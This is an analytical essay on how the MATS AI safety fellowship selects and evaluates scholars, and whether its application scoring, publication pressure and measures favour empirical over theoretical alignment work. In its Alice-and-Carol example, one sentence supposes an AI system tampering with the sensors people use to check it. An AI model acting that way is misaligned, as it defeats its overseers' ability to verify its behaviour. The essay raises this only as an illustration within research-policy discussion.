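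Another reader replied that researchers can sometimes find new ways to study neglected questions empirically. This reader argued that so few people work on interpretability that nobody may have tried, and that useful discoveries often begin when a simple experiment gives a strange result. The first reader agreed that this was worth trying but saw little sign of researchers moving towards the hard problems. The interviews cannot settle this disagreement, because employers know which experiments they want done but may not know whether someone outside their research programmes is close to a better idea.

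### How one applicant found a stream

MATS had 1,331 applicants for its summer round, compared with 429 for the winter. Some of the increase may be due to an easier first step, since summer applicants began with a short form and answered mentors' questions only weeks later.

One applicant recorded spending 31 hours applying to the summer round. The applicant wrote answers for 13 of the 40 available mentors, not counting two who sent follow-up questions. Only three of the 13 offered an interview. Altogether the applicant received invitations from 12 mentors and offers from five, which was unusually many. One offer came from a mentor whose questions the applicant had not had time to answer.

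Most interviews lasted 15 to 30 minutes. Some mentors wanted to brainstorm research ideas, and others only answered the applicant's questions. The applicant had prepared by reading the mentors' papers closely, but later thought it would have been better to practise coming up with projects. Some mentors had also moved on to subjects unrelated to their published work, so their papers could give an applicant the wrong idea of the stream.

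The items on the applicant's CV that most interested mentors were a benchmark for testing whether a model has lost dangerous knowledge and work at METR on how well models act independently. Mentors asked much less about software engineering or a more conceptual survey of AI deception. The applicant concluded that machine-learning research close to a mentor's interests mattered much more than other experience.

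This account comes from one person with an empirical background, and a theorist who applied to Kosoy would have had a different experience. Nanda also pointed out that his stream relied on its work task and held no interviews. Still, the account shows how experimental experience can make someone attractive to many streams. A short interview is enough to discuss a benchmark the applicant has already built, but the hiring study recommended weeks of conversation for finding Connectors.

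If someone declined an offer, MATS made an offer to the next person in the mentor's ranking. One applicant eventually took an opportunity outside MATS, so five mentors had to choose someone else.

### Recruiting governance mentors

MATS could expand oversight and control because it already knew researchers who wanted to mentor in those areas, but it had to search for governance mentors. Before the summer round, it approached 25 researchers in AI governance, policy and national security and asked them to tell their contacts. Seven more governance researchers expressed interest. MATS had promised at least two governance mentors for the summer in its retrospective, and it confirmed four within days of publishing it. Kidd said the number would be six if it included Matija Franklin and Philip Moreira Tomei, who worked mainly on aligning AI with human values.

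MATS said it made the effort because there was a growing consensus that policy could help reduce the risk of catastrophe, and because more programmes were needed to train people for policy work. Technical governance, which uses technical research to help design and enforce rules for AI, suited MATS particularly well. MATS planned to use the summer's results to decide whether to continue.

A reader who worked in AI policy thought the change was too slow and pointed out that ERA, another fellowship, was giving two-thirds of its places to governance and technical governance. Kidd replied that MATS had enough money for its summer plans but too few governance mentors, who could already choose among several other fellowships. Some mentors might also have avoided MATS because of its name and its links to Berkeley's rationalist community, a group interested in reasoning and the long-term future.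 MATS was considering ways to support researchers who did not want to associate with that community.

MATS was planning an advisory board of senior researchers, which could have affected theory more than the four governance streams did. Its effect would depend on who joined. Members from the large developers would know which experiments their own teams needed, and might give less support to a theorist whose work would take years to judge. A few theorists on the board could defend a good proposal that MATS staff found hard to assess. Either way, the board would give more weight to trusted experts' opinions of a mentor, which were already the subject of one of MATS's six questions.

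### Theory after MIRI changed course

Changes outside MATS's control also affected the supply of theorists. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that had pioneered agent foundations, wound down that work and by spring 2024 was moving into technical governance. MATS had already lost its closest link to MIRI's research, because neither Nate Soares, who had led the institute, nor Vivek Hebbar mentored in Winter 2023-24.

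MIRI, one of the two organisations best known for alignment theory, had lost a research programme. Kidd said he would have been excited to see Hebbar and four others, including former scholars, continue their "empirical agent foundations" work there. He was also excited about MIRI's new governance research. The other organisation, ARC, had lost a founder when Christiano left for the US government's AI Safety Institute, a move Kidd read as a possible endorsement of AI control.

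MIRI's decision may have discouraged theorists elsewhere. A researcher whom MIRI had once supported argued that many people took its apparent admission of defeat as proof that any similar approach was doomed. The researcher disagreed, and blamed some of MIRI's trouble on its isolation, poor organisation and neglect of earlier research. If that is right, a different group could still succeed with agent foundations. But newcomers were also less likely to hear of the subject. According to another reader, the introductory course from which SERI had recruited its first participants had dropped its module on it.

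The Winter 2023-24 cohort had four conceptual mentors and three mixed ones. Kosoy had a stream in a later round, and had already got one researcher from an earlier cohort hired to work on her agenda. Ward and Gross worked with Summer 2024 scholars on theorems and proofs, though neither would stand out as a theorist in a list of mentors. Abram Demski and ARC were offering theory streams by 2026. Theory had survived at MATS, but it depended on so few people that losing even one could remove a large part of it.

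Theorists had a few other places to go. When a physics doctoral student asked how to try alignment research, one reader suggested PIBBSS, a fellowship for people from other disciplines. Others recommended MATS as a way to meet researchers and hear arguments for different approaches. A critic thought MATS would use up the student's energy on work with quick results, and that $30,000 a year would be enough to start thinking about alignment independently. Kidd disagreed with the critic about the value of mentorship, but he also wanted some scholars to have one or two years of unconditional funding so they would not need to write a competitive grant application so early.

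### Growth in 2025 and a second hiring study

By Summer 2025 MATS had so many mentors that it could run a theory stream of one or two people without taking much from the other streams. Its totals for that round do not show how many such streams there were. Longterm Wiki, an unofficial reference site, says the programme has produced over 160 publications, which advanced four mainly empirical agendas: mechanistic interpretability, sparse feature analysis, activation engineering and evaluations. This list is weak evidence about the 2025 cohorts, because it covers every cohort since the start and a short summary would tend to mention the best-known subjects.

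The evidence about employers is better. In late 2025, John Teichman conducted interviews for MATS with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Technical organisations still strongly preferred Iterators, but most expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems took over more of the routine work of running experiments. Some teams at large developers said AI had completely changed how they worked in three years. Senior engineers used the new tools well because they could recognise bad code, while junior engineers often accepted it and created problems for others to fix.

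The interviewees also had too few senior people to supervise beginners, so they were extremely selective and relied above all on having worked with a candidate or on a recommendation from someone they trusted. A mentor could therefore influence a scholar's next job as well as their research. Some employers found three months too short to tell whether a scholar could work without close supervision, and wanted longer trials. Others proposed four-week trials, which would test many more people but produce less research and make it even harder to recognise a Connector.

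When a reader asked whether anyone had checked how well the 2024 study had held up, someone answering for MATS said it had not done so formally, but thought the three types were still useful and that large developers increasingly wanted people with the skills of both Connectors and Iterators. The 2024 interviewees had made no consistent predictions about future needs, so the later forecast may be wrong. If it is right, MATS would have to start training more Connectors before most employers were ready to hire them, because Connectors take years to develop and the employers expected to need them within two years.

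## 2026: tracks, pooled streams and central review of applications

In Summer 2026 MATS began scoring applications centrally before the streams chose among them. It planned to take 120 scholars. Besides individual mentors, MATS worked with research groups such as Anthropic's Alignment Science team, Redwood Research, ARC and the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic pooled its mentors in one large stream, and scholars in that stream didn't learn who would supervise them until the second week. Theory still had its own track, with a handful of streams.

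### Tracks and streams

MATS already had five tracks in Summer 2025. Longterm Wiki's *MATS Summer 2026 Program*, which preserves MATS's page from March 2026, also lists five: Empirical, Theory, Policy and Strategy, Technical Governance, and Compute Infrastructure. MATS has offered seven since Autumn 2026. Empirical and Theory kept their names. Policy & Governance, Strategy & Forecasting and Systems Security seem to cover much the same subjects as the other three earlier tracks, while Biosecurity and Founding & Field-Building are new.

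MATS calls Empirical its largest track and tells applicants to choose it if their main tool is machine-learning engineering. The Theory track aims for lasting conceptual progress, mostly through reasoning and proof. Applicants therefore choose between empirical and theoretical work on the first form, though they can apply to several tracks.

The table shows stream counts from MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research*, which covers the Winter 2027 round (19 January to 10 April).

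| Track | Streams | Streams in no other track |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 34 | 21 |
| Policy & Governance | 11 | 8 |
| Biosecurity | 9 | 2 |
| Theory | 6 | 2 |
| Founding & Field-Building | 6 | 3 |
| Strategy & Forecasting | 4 | 1 |
| Systems Security | 4 | 2 |

The list contains 56 different streams, 17 of which appear in more than one track. Empirical includes 61% of the 56 and Theory 11%. Four of the six Theory streams are also in Empirical, and the other two, ARC's and Richard Ngo's, are only in Theory.

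MATS does not say how many places each track has, and the number of streams is a poor guide to that number. Anthropic's pooled stream had 13 mentors in the summer but counts as one stream, so the table probably understates how many mentors offer experiments on alignment. However, seven of the 34 empirical streams are also biosecurity streams, and some of their work has little to do with alignment.

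The list may be incomplete. It omits Abram Demski, but MATS describes his stream on the Theory track's page, along with another on making models better at conceptual reasoning. That page still gives the autumn dates, so it may combine streams from two rounds.

### How the megastream works

MATS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Megastream* describes the pooled stream for Summer 2026. Despite the stream's name, all 13 listed mentors work at Anthropic. They include Ethan Perez, who has mentored since 2023, and researchers who lead work on interpretability and on model welfare, which concerns whether AI systems have interests that matter morally. Applicants apply once to the whole group and can name the mentors they prefer.

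At the start of the programme, Anthropic runs a session in which dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood, OpenAI and other organisations pitch projects. Scholars can also pitch their own. They then have about a week to try projects and look for early signs that one will fail, before submitting their preferences. From the second week, each scholar has a project. Whoever pitched it becomes the primary mentor and makes the main decisions about milestones, while other researchers can join as co-mentors. Scholars meet their mentors weekly, and some teams also hold short daily meetings among themselves.

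A scholar can learn something useful about a proposed experiment in a week. If a researcher proposes a better monitor for catching models that write harmful code, for example, the scholar can run an existing monitor on a few hundred examples, check whether it already catches nearly all of them, and estimate the cost of a larger test. Scholars learn much less from a week spent on a conjecture, because most conjectures worth proving will still be unproved after a week, whether or not they are true.

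The stream has always been meant for empirical researchers. Its agenda includes model organisms, control, scalable oversight, security, ways to make models resist attacks, and inverse scaling, which is the search for tasks on which larger models do worse. MATS wants applicants who can run many experiments quickly, which is close to the 2024 hiring study's description of an Iterator.

In Autumn 2026 the megastream became the "Anthropic Stream". MATS kept the pitch session and the trial week, but its new description of the stream does not mention Redwood or OpenAI researchers pitching projects, and no longer mentions that applicants can name preferred mentors. Redwood has a separate stream for control research.

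### Who chooses the question

Some smaller streams give scholars less choice than the megastream does, and others give them more. The table draws on MATS's descriptions for 2026 and Winter 2027.

| Stream | How a scholar gets a project |
|---|---|
| Megastream | researchers pitch, scholars try projects for about a week, and assignment follows |
| Redwood Research | mentors assign projects by default but will hear pitches |
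| A Google DeepMind stream on monitoring | teams of two or three choose from the mentor's list |
| Apollo Research, on scheming | mentors set the overall direction |
| Abram Demski | he and the scholar agree on a topic by week two |
| ARC | mentor and scholar decide together, with ARC's research goals in mind |
| Paul Riechers and Adam Shai | scholars choose and lead a project within the mentors' framework |

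One Google DeepMind mentor warns scholars not to expect to work on their own research idea. Another proposes about five projects, then expects the scholar to take full responsibility for one and treat the mentor's suggestions as advice.

A megastream scholar can choose among dozens of questions, more than most individual mentors could offer. But researchers have usually framed those questions before the scholar arrives, and answering them means running experiments. Demski's scholars work on a much narrower subject, but they help to define the question.

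An experimental mentor can give a newcomer a model, a measurement and a comparison to make, but in theoretical research, finding the right formal definition may be most of the work. Because theory questions are so open-ended, MATS asks that theory applicants be able to do research independently. This gives theorists more freedom but makes theory harder to enter, since a newcomer already needs some of the judgement that a mentor is supposed to teach.

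Not every experimentalist assigns projects. Lee Sharkey, who works on reverse-engineering networks, says he will not tell scholars to pursue a particular direction, because he thinks good research depends on their own motivation. But he wants projects to draw on a particular method for splitting a network's parameters into components, which limits the questions scholars can choose.

### Demski and trust between agents

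MATS's *Abram Demski* describes the 2026 stream that most clearly belongs to agent foundations. Demski argues that a safety technique is only as good as the argument for its safety. Nobody can prove a system safe without assumptions, so researchers should state them and rigorously connect them to the conclusion. He thinks experiments are a weaker guide when the subject is intelligent, because an agent can break a pattern that held before, sometimes on purpose.

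His main project asks when one agent can justifiably trust another, and begins with an agent that has to trust itself. Even this case is hard. Suppose an agent reasons in a formal system *T* and wants to approve a future version of itself that also uses *T*. It would like to know that whatever *T* proves is true. Löb's theorem gets in the way:

if *T* ⊢ (□*P* → *P*), then *T* ⊢ *P*.

Here *T* ⊢ *P* means that *T* proves the statement *P*, and □*P* is the statement, expressed within *T*, that *T* proves *P*. If *T* could prove "if *T* proves *P*, then *P*" for every *P*, it would also prove every *P*, including the false ones. So the agent needs some other reason to trust its successor.

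Applicants must be able to read and write proofs and know some probability and expected utility theory. Demski prefers people who also know updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have judged best before seeing its evidence. It also helps, though less, to know logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or disproved yet.

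He says that an applicant's fit is roughly proportional to philosophical skill multiplied by mathematical skill. On a scale of one to ten, someone with five in each would score 25, while someone with nine in one and one in the other would score nine. A philosopher with almost no mathematics would probably struggle to produce or check proofs. Few degrees teach both subjects to a high level, so far fewer people have this combination than can train a model.

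Demski also has a more speculative project that could help sooner. He tries to guess what advice engineers would draw from a finished theory of trust, and uses the guess to suggest machine-learning research. So even this stream, at the conceptual end of the programme, may lead to experiments.

### ARC and the other theory streams

A toy case shows how ARC's search for mathematical explanations of neural networks differs from measuring their behaviour. Suppose a neuron outputs max(0, *w*·*x*), where *w* is its list of weights and the entries of the input *x* are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. An experimenter can estimate the neuron's average output by running it on thousands of inputs. A mathematician can calculate the average from the weights alone:

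E[max(0, *w*·*x*)] = |*w*| / √(2π) ≈ 0.4 |*w*|.

Later layers of a real network receive inputs with a much messier distribution, so a mathematician would need approximations and a way to tell when they fail.

ARC pairs each scholar with the mentor who best suits their skills and interests, and most scholars work on several projects. They typically spend about a quarter of their time learning about other researchers' work or collaborating with them.

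Ngo is the other mentor who is only in the Theory track. He declined to take scholars beyond the training phase in Winter 2022-23, but had a stream by Summer 2026. In MATS's *Richard Ngo*, he proposes a theory of "coalitional agency" and warns that the work will be highly abstract and exploratory. He wants to understand how agents model, threaten or merge with one another, and how their values change. For the summer he mainly wanted people with strong mathematical backgrounds, but in his later description he requires only clear and curious thinking.

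The four streams in both Theory and Empirical are quite different from one another:

- Shafi Goldwasser and Orr Paradise study when AI systems can prove that their outputs are correct. MATS describes their contributions as mainly theoretical, though their papers often pair a theorem with an experiment.
- Andrew Saxe and Nischal Mainali use simplified models to build theories of how networks learn, including how training can produce misalignment.
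- Riechers and Shai continue the work on networks' representations of hidden states that Riechers began as a scholar in Winter 2023-24. They accept mathematicians and engineers, so their stream is probably mixed.
- Patrick Butlin's scholars study what would give an AI system moral status. This is conceptual work, but it is not alignment theory.

Going by these descriptions, about four of the 56 streams will mainly produce alignment theory, or five if Demski takes part. In Winter 2023-24, MATS had four conceptual mentors out of 23. The amount of theory may therefore have stayed roughly the same while the rest of the programme grew, although the two counts aren't directly comparable because a stream can have more than one mentor.

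The Theory track's name doesn't reliably indicate what its scholars will do. In May 2026 the track also included Sharkey's interpretability stream and a stream on singular learning theory, which uses geometry to study how neural networks learn. The singular learning theory mentors wanted people willing to run machine-learning experiments, and by default looked for publications as evidence of research ability.

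### Central review, stage by stage

The most detailed account of the new review process is *MATS fellow selection*, an analysis of the five cohorts from Summer 2024 to Summer 2026, dated 10 May 2026. Its standing is unclear because it is unsigned and appeared on a website separate from MATS's own. It draws on anonymised applications and mentors' ratings of scholars, which suggests that it was an internal project. But it expands MATS as "Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security", which MATS's 2026 programme pages do not, and some of its summaries contradict its tables. MATS confirms that it holds a "centralized review period" before streams carry out further evaluations, but does not confirm the scoring method or the figures below.

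According to the analysis, each stream used to review its own applicants, although MATS had already centralised part of the process for Winter 2026. *Cross-cohort validation & discovery* reports that the number of applicants rose from 878 in Winter 2024-25 to 2,210 in Summer 2026. MATS probably centralised review because reading so many applications separately for dozens of streams would have been slow.

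*Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* describes three stages for the summer. In Stage 1, applicants gave their background and motivation and chose their tracks. A language model removed those who clearly fell below a minimum standard and suggested suitable streams for the rest. In Stage 2, a language model graded applications against written criteria. For the Empirical track, the grades produced a composite score:

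score = 0.50 × *r* × research + 0.35 × technical + 0.15 × soft skills,

technical = 0.50 × machine-learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics.

The multiplier *r* was 1 for research experience directly relevant to the applicant's chosen streams, 0.85 for adjacent experience and 0.60 for distant experience. The roughly 600 highest-scoring applicants advanced to Stage 3 and applied to particular streams, which reviewed and ranked them. MATS made about 120 offers and waitlisted around 63 others.

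*Stream–applicant matching* counts 1,059 people in Stage 3, many more than 600. The larger figure probably includes applicants from other tracks and people who advanced by special routes. Of the 108 people who accepted an offer, 37% joined their first-choice stream and 61% joined one of their top three.

### What central review could do to theorists

Mathematics makes up only 7% of the composite score (0.35 × 0.20), compared with 28% for the two kinds of engineering. Suppose reviewers mark each skill out of ten. A mathematician who gets nine for research in a distant field, ten for mathematics, two for machine-learning engineering, three for software engineering and six for soft skills has a composite score of about 5.0. An engineer who gets six for directly relevant research, five for mathematics, eight for each kind of engineering and six for soft skills has about 6.5. The mathematician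 could fall below the cutoff even though an interpretability mentor might have preferred them.

This formula applied only to the Empirical track. The analysis does not cover how MATS scored theory applicants, so readers cannot tell whether they did better or worse than before. A separate track could protect theorists, because they would not have to compete with engineers at programming. But if the criteria rewarded publications or a well-known employer, a central reviewer could reject someone with an original idea before a theorist had read the application. Wentworth found theorists hard to recognise partly because many explain their ideas badly, and a language model that judges only the written explanation could miss them for the same reason.

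Central review also has advantages for theorists. In Summer 2024, one applicant spent 31 hours applying, much of it answering different mentors' questions. For Summer 2026, MATS estimated that the general application would take one to two hours, and only applicants who advanced had to take further tests. A mathematician who had never heard of Demski or ARC could choose the Theory track and find them later.

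MATS also advanced 14 applicants outside its formula because they scored high on CodeSignal, the programming test. Streams ranked five of them, but none of the 14 lowest-scoring applicants who had advanced through the formula. These numbers are tiny, but they suggest that a composite score can miss people with one outstanding skill. MATS could create a similar route for applicants with an outstanding proof or essay.

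The process changed again for the autumn. Applicants now choose streams in the second stage and complete evaluations specific to their tracks before the central review ends. For the Theory track, MATS values a demonstrated ability to do hard formal work more than any particular background, and ideally wants written evidence of it. A good reader could judge that work fairly, but someone who has only discussed their best ideas with friends would have little to submit.

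Streams still decide their own final rankings. *Convergent & exploratory analyses* puts the median correlation between the composite score and a stream's own ranking at about 0.20, where 1 is perfect agreement. Some streams followed the score closely, while others weakly to moderately favored lower-scoring applicants, though *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* warns that many streams ranked only a few people.

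### What the scores predicted

The composite score probably predicts success less well than it appears to. Its AUC, which here is the chance that an applicant whom a stream ranked had a higher score than one whom no stream ranked, was 0.82 among all empirical applicants but 0.68 among those who reached Stage 3. Random scores would give 0.5. The 0.82 figure is partly circular, because applicants with low scores rarely reached the stage at which streams could rank them.

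The score also barely correlated with performance on a take-home test that Anthropic designed for the megastream. The correlation was 0.05 among 87 people, with a plausible range from −0.17 to 0.26. These people had already passed the central review, so the result is weak evidence about applicants whom the review rejected.

*Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares CodeSignal scores with admission decisions and with mentors' later ratings of scholars' skill, research, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its aims.

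| Cohort | AUC for admission | Correlation with ratings | Scholars with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024-25 | 0.71 | −0.11 | 57 |
| Summer 2025 | 0.70 | −0.18 | 70 |
| Winter 2026 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 71 |

Applicants with high test scores were more likely to be admitted, but their mentors did not later rate them more highly than other scholars. With about 70 scholars, the true correlation could be about 0.2 even if the measured one is zero. Three similar results make a strong positive relationship among admitted scholars unlikely.

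Programming skill could help everyone and still appear not to matter among the people admitted. Suppose a mentor admits people whose programming and research skills add up to at least 12 out of 20. Weak programmers then get in only if they are excellent researchers, while excellent programmers can get in with mediocre research skills. Among the people admitted, better programmers would therefore tend to be worse researchers, which could hide the benefit of programming skill. To test properly whether programming skill matters, MATS would have to admit some people without looking at their scores.

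The analysis recommends dropping CodeSignal or giving it less weight. MATS's pages for later rounds still mention coding assessments but do not specify their weight. Giving the test less weight would remove one advantage that experienced programmers have, but would do little for theorists who never had to take it.

Other parts of an application also predicted mentors' ratings weakly. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* states that application features explain at most about a quarter of the variance in those ratings, but its own table gives 8% for Winter 2024-25, 34% for Summer 2025 and 26% for Winter 2026. Chance may have inflated all three figures. Five measurements unrelated to the ratings would explain about 9% of the variance among 57 people by chance, so the 8% may not reflect any real relationship. The analysis used more measurements for the later cohorts, so chance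 could have added even more to their figures.

Mentors' ratings are imperfect too, because a single overall impression accounted for 60% to 70% of the variation in the four ratings. A mentor who liked a scholar's research may also have given generous scores on the other three. Average ratings barely changed between Summer 2024 and Winter 2026, including after MATS centralised part of the review. Summer 2026, the first round with full central review, had no ratings yet.

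### Different streams want different skills

*Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* covers 34 empirical streams from Summer 2026, leaving out Nanda's because he ran his own selection. It estimates how each skill affected an applicant's chance of being ranked by at least one stream. The table converts these estimates into odds multipliers, so 2.0 would mean that an applicant one standard deviation above average in a skill had twice the odds of an applicant who was average in that skill and equal in the others.

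| Skill | Interpretability | Dangerous-capability evaluations | Control and oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant research | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Machine-learning engineering | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Software engineering | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Mathematics | 3.2 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Soft skills | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

Mathematics mattered most for interpretability, while control and oversight streams favoured software engineering and soft skills. According to the text of the analysis, control streams counted mathematics strongly against applicants, but the table shows a small positive effect. All these estimates are rough because each kind of stream ranked only 41 to 60 people and the skills overlap. The low figure for soft skills in evaluations, for instance, may be an artefact of the data.

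The interpretability result is large enough to take more seriously, and it fits the experience of Bilal Chughtai and other scholars who used pure mathematics to study networks. A single composite score is a compromise between streams whose mentors want different people. The analysis suggests giving each kind of stream its own advisory score, which would help a mathematician who reaches Stage 3. MATS would also have to use those separate scores in Stage 2 to help one who would otherwise miss the cut.

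## What MATS measures, and whether that favours empirical work

At MATS, a scholar's work is judged mainly by their mentor. The most detailed figures are for Winter 2023-24, when mentors rated scholars halfway through the programme and predicted what each could achieve in the next year. Former scholars marked the research plans, an audience marked the final talks, and outside funders decided whether to pay for more research. MATS published none of these results separately for theorists, so the last column of the table is a judgement about how a good theorist would do after ten weeks.

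| Measure | Who judged | Result | Likely effect on a good theorist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth, breadth, taste and theory of change | mentor | averages of 7.4, 6.9, 7.2 and 7.0 out of 10 | small, if the mentor is also a theorist |
| Could publish a first-author paper at a top conference | mentor | 43 of 56 scholars (77%) | unfavourable |
| Could get a job offer from a safety team at an AI lab | mentor | 23 of 56 (41%) | unfavourable |
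| Could found an AI safety research organisation | mentor | 9 of 56 (16%) | unclear |
| Research plan | ten former scholars | median of 76 out of 100 | slightly unfavourable |
| Final talk | audience | average of 86 out of 100 | small |
| Grant from the Long-Term Future Fund | the fund | 30 of 42 applicants (71%) | unclear |
| Papers | conference reviewers and other researchers | 19 on MATS's list | unfavourable |

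### Ratings and forecasts

Depth means technical skill in the scholar's own area, and breadth means knowledge of the field's main agendas. Taste is judgement about which questions to pursue and when to drop one. A theory of change explains how the research would make a good outcome from AI more likely.

The depth rating is fair to theorists. When MATS asked scholars to rate their own depth, it told those doing pure theory to consider their mathematics, and those in mechanistic interpretability to consider how well they used the software tools. Taste is harder to judge in theoretical work. On the scale MATS gave scholars, a five means they can tell when they are stuck but may not find a direction that gives good results, and an eight means they usually find and pursue fruitful directions alone. A theorist might spend the whole programme showing that three plausible definitions of trust all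 fail. A mentor who knows the subject could see good taste in the choice of definitions, but would have few results to judge it by.

Scholars also rated themselves at the start and end. On average they reported gains of 1.53 points in depth, 1.93 in breadth, 1.35 in taste and 1.25 in theory of change. There was no comparison group, so these figures cannot show how much the same people would have learned elsewhere. Mentors tended to rate scholars higher than scholars rated themselves.

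MATS also asked mentors for an overall rating, but changed the question between cohorts. In Summer 2023 it asked how strongly they supported the scholar's *research* continuing, and in the winter how strongly they believed the *scholar* should receive further support. The average answer was 8.1 out of 10 both times, but the second question suits theorists better, because a mentor can support a promising person whose first conjecture turned out to be false.

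These scores are too high to separate scholars well. In Summer 2023, 94% of scholars received at least seven. A reader thought seven and eight should count as neutral, as they do in customer surveys. One mentor replied that they had given sevens and eights to people they were excited about, and had felt bad about giving a nine or ten unless it was obviously deserved. Mentors have different standards, as MATS acknowledged, so a theorist with a strict mentor could score lower than a weaker experimenter with a generous one.

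The three forecasts in the table depend more on the type of research. Mentors said which outcomes they thought a scholar was likely to be able to achieve within a year "if they wanted to", so the figures estimate ability rather than actual outcomes. A theorem can get into a machine-learning conference, but a promising definition with no theorem yet is hard to turn into a paper. The forecast about jobs at large AI developers also reflects what those companies wanted, mainly people who could run experiments quickly. Founding an organisation might suit someone with a new conceptual agenda, though few theorists would have such an agenda ready within a year.

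Mentors counted different things as success. When MATS asked about the biggest effect of their mentoring, one mentor expected the projects to produce at least one influential paper at a top conference. Vanessa Kosoy mentioned the researcher hired to work on her agenda and several valuable Alignment Forum posts, which a count of conference papers would not include.

### Research plans, talks and grants

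Markers gave each research plan up to 20 points for describing a danger from AI, 40 for the theory of change and 40 for the planned activities and outputs. Median scores were 15, 32 and 32. MATS told scholars to follow the SMART principles, a management checklist whose letters usually stand for specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound.

An experimenter can meet that standard by promising to train three models by week six and compare their error rates. A theorist cannot promise a proof by week six, but could promise to test four definitions against a fixed set of examples. The format therefore inconveniences theorists more than it excludes them. The other 60 points might even favour them, since theorists often choose problems by thinking about how an advanced system could go wrong. However, getting from a theorem to a safer system usually takes more steps than getting there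 from an experimental result, and a marker can doubt any of them.

The plan mattered because MATS used the marks, together with mentors' endorsements and outside funding, to decide who got an extension. These criteria overlapped, because MATS had designed the plan around the application form of the Long-Term Future Fund, and many scholars reused parts of their plan when they applied for a grant. A grantmaker from the fund also ran a workshop on how the fund makes decisions. This helped with grant-writing, in which 69% of scholars lacked confidence at the start and 82% were confident at the end. But a theorist who struggled to explain a project in the fund's terms could lose both marks and funding as a result.

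The final talks had lower stakes. Each lasted ten minutes, and the audience gave up to 50 points for explaining what the scholar had done, 30 for why it mattered and 20 for style. This format may be easier for an experimenter, who can show a chart, than for a theorist, who may need five minutes to introduce the definitions. But the average talk received 15 evaluations and high marks, and MATS did not list the talk among its criteria for an extension.

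### The pressure to publish

Scholars worried about publishing more than about any other obstacle to a career in the field. In Summer 2023, the share who named their publication record as an obstacle rose during the programme to 75%. In Winter 2023-24, the share fell during the programme but was still over 60% at the end.

MATS thought the winter scholars had focused more deliberately on a publishable project, instead of repeatedly changing direction or doing work they could not publish. Staff had the same impression from talking to scholars. If they were right, scholars were responding to the pressure, and anyone choosing between a measurable experiment and an open-ended conceptual question had a reason to pick the experiment.

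The change has other possible explanations. The research phase lasted eight weeks in the summer and ten in the winter, and Neel Nanda's scholars began their winter projects before they reached Berkeley. Sixteen of the 23 winter mentors were new, so different supervision may have caused the change. The survey also asked about obstacles, not papers, so a scholar who gave up on a job at a large developer might have stopped naming publication record as an obstacle without having published anything.

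In Summer 2023, some mentors had instead told scholars to change direction often. MATS accepted this because it expected more of its impact to come from what scholars did later than from their research in the programme. Frequent changes may suit some theorists, who can discard a bad definition in a day, but would not suit someone who needs a month to learn the mathematics before finding out whether an idea is any good.

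One reader of the Summer 2023 retrospective agreed that training good researchers mattered more than research output, but thought output was still a decent way to judge the training. The reader argued that good original work during the programme is a strong sign of future ability, and that a cohort with none should make MATS consider changes. But the reader also saw that this test can mislead, because a scholar may produce a good paper only because the mentor handed over a project that was ready to go. Experimenters are more likely to benefit from this, because their mentors can more easily supply such projects.

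Scholars who credited more of MATS's value to their mentor were more likely to have published. MATS suggested that mentors were especially valuable to those scholars, though success may also have made scholars more grateful to their mentors.

Citation counts would favour papers on larger subjects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good paper is cited by one in ten later papers on the same subject. If researchers write 200 papers a year on interpretability and 20 on agent foundations, a good interpretability paper gets 20 citations a year and an equally good agent foundations paper gets two. A programme that ranked scholars by citations would have to correct for the size of each subject.

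### Alice and Bob

John Wentworth, who had mentored theorists and experimenters together in 2022, argued in *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024) that the whole field rewarded people for choosing easy problems. In his main example, two new computer science graduates, Alice and Bob, enter MATS or a similar programme.

Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when the evidence people can see is misleading. After a few months she understands much better why the problem is hard. She correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate between models. He produces small but tangible results and feels he is making progress, so he continues, and funders keep paying him.

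According to Wentworth, Bob has not made progress on any problem that is likely to decide whether alignment succeeds. But funders can easily see that he has made progress on *something*, while nobody can easily measure his effect on humanity's survival. If the same thing happens to many people, most of the field ends up on easy problems. Wentworth accepts that this could happen even if the easy problems were the right ones, so he needs a separate argument to show that favouring tractable work is a mistake.

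Alice would not be a complete failure by MATS's measures. Taste includes knowing when to stop, so a perceptive mentor could rate her highly, and mentors who encouraged changes of direction might praise her decision. But she would have no paper and little to show a funder. She would also have left theory, so mentors looking for experienced theorists would have one fewer to choose from.

Wentworth adds a second mechanism, which affects what people work on before anyone judges them. Carol studies the same problem as Alice and realises that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check it. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without relying on the sensors, sees no way to begin, and turns back to something easier. She finds a reason only afterwards, such as that an easier version will make useful marginal progress. Wentworth thinks people like Carol usually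 don't ask whether the easier work helps, because their friends and colleagues treat it as useful.

A ten-week deadline could make Carol switch to an easier problem sooner, but the research plan might make her notice the switch, since she would have to connect the easier problem to a specific danger. The plan came halfway through the programme, when changing the project would already have set her back.

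### A small model of selection

The numbers in this model are invented. Suppose 100 scholars start on problems like Bob's and 100 on problems like Alice's. In each round, which might be an extension or a year's grant, 80% of the first group continue and 40% of the second do.

| Rounds completed | Like Bob | Like Alice | Bob's share of those left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 | 80 | 40 | 67% |
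| 2 | 64 | 16 | 80% |
| 3 | 51 | 6 | 89% |

After two rounds the mix is 80 to 20, although nobody has changed their opinion about which problems matter. In general, if *B*ₙ and *A*ₙ are the numbers left after *n* rounds, and *p* and *q* are the chances of continuing,

*B*ₙ / *A*ₙ = (*B*₀ / *A*₀) × (*p* / *q*)ⁿ.

Only the ratio of the two chances affects the mix. Chances of 40% and 20% would also give an 80 to 20 split after two rounds, but far fewer people would be left in each group.

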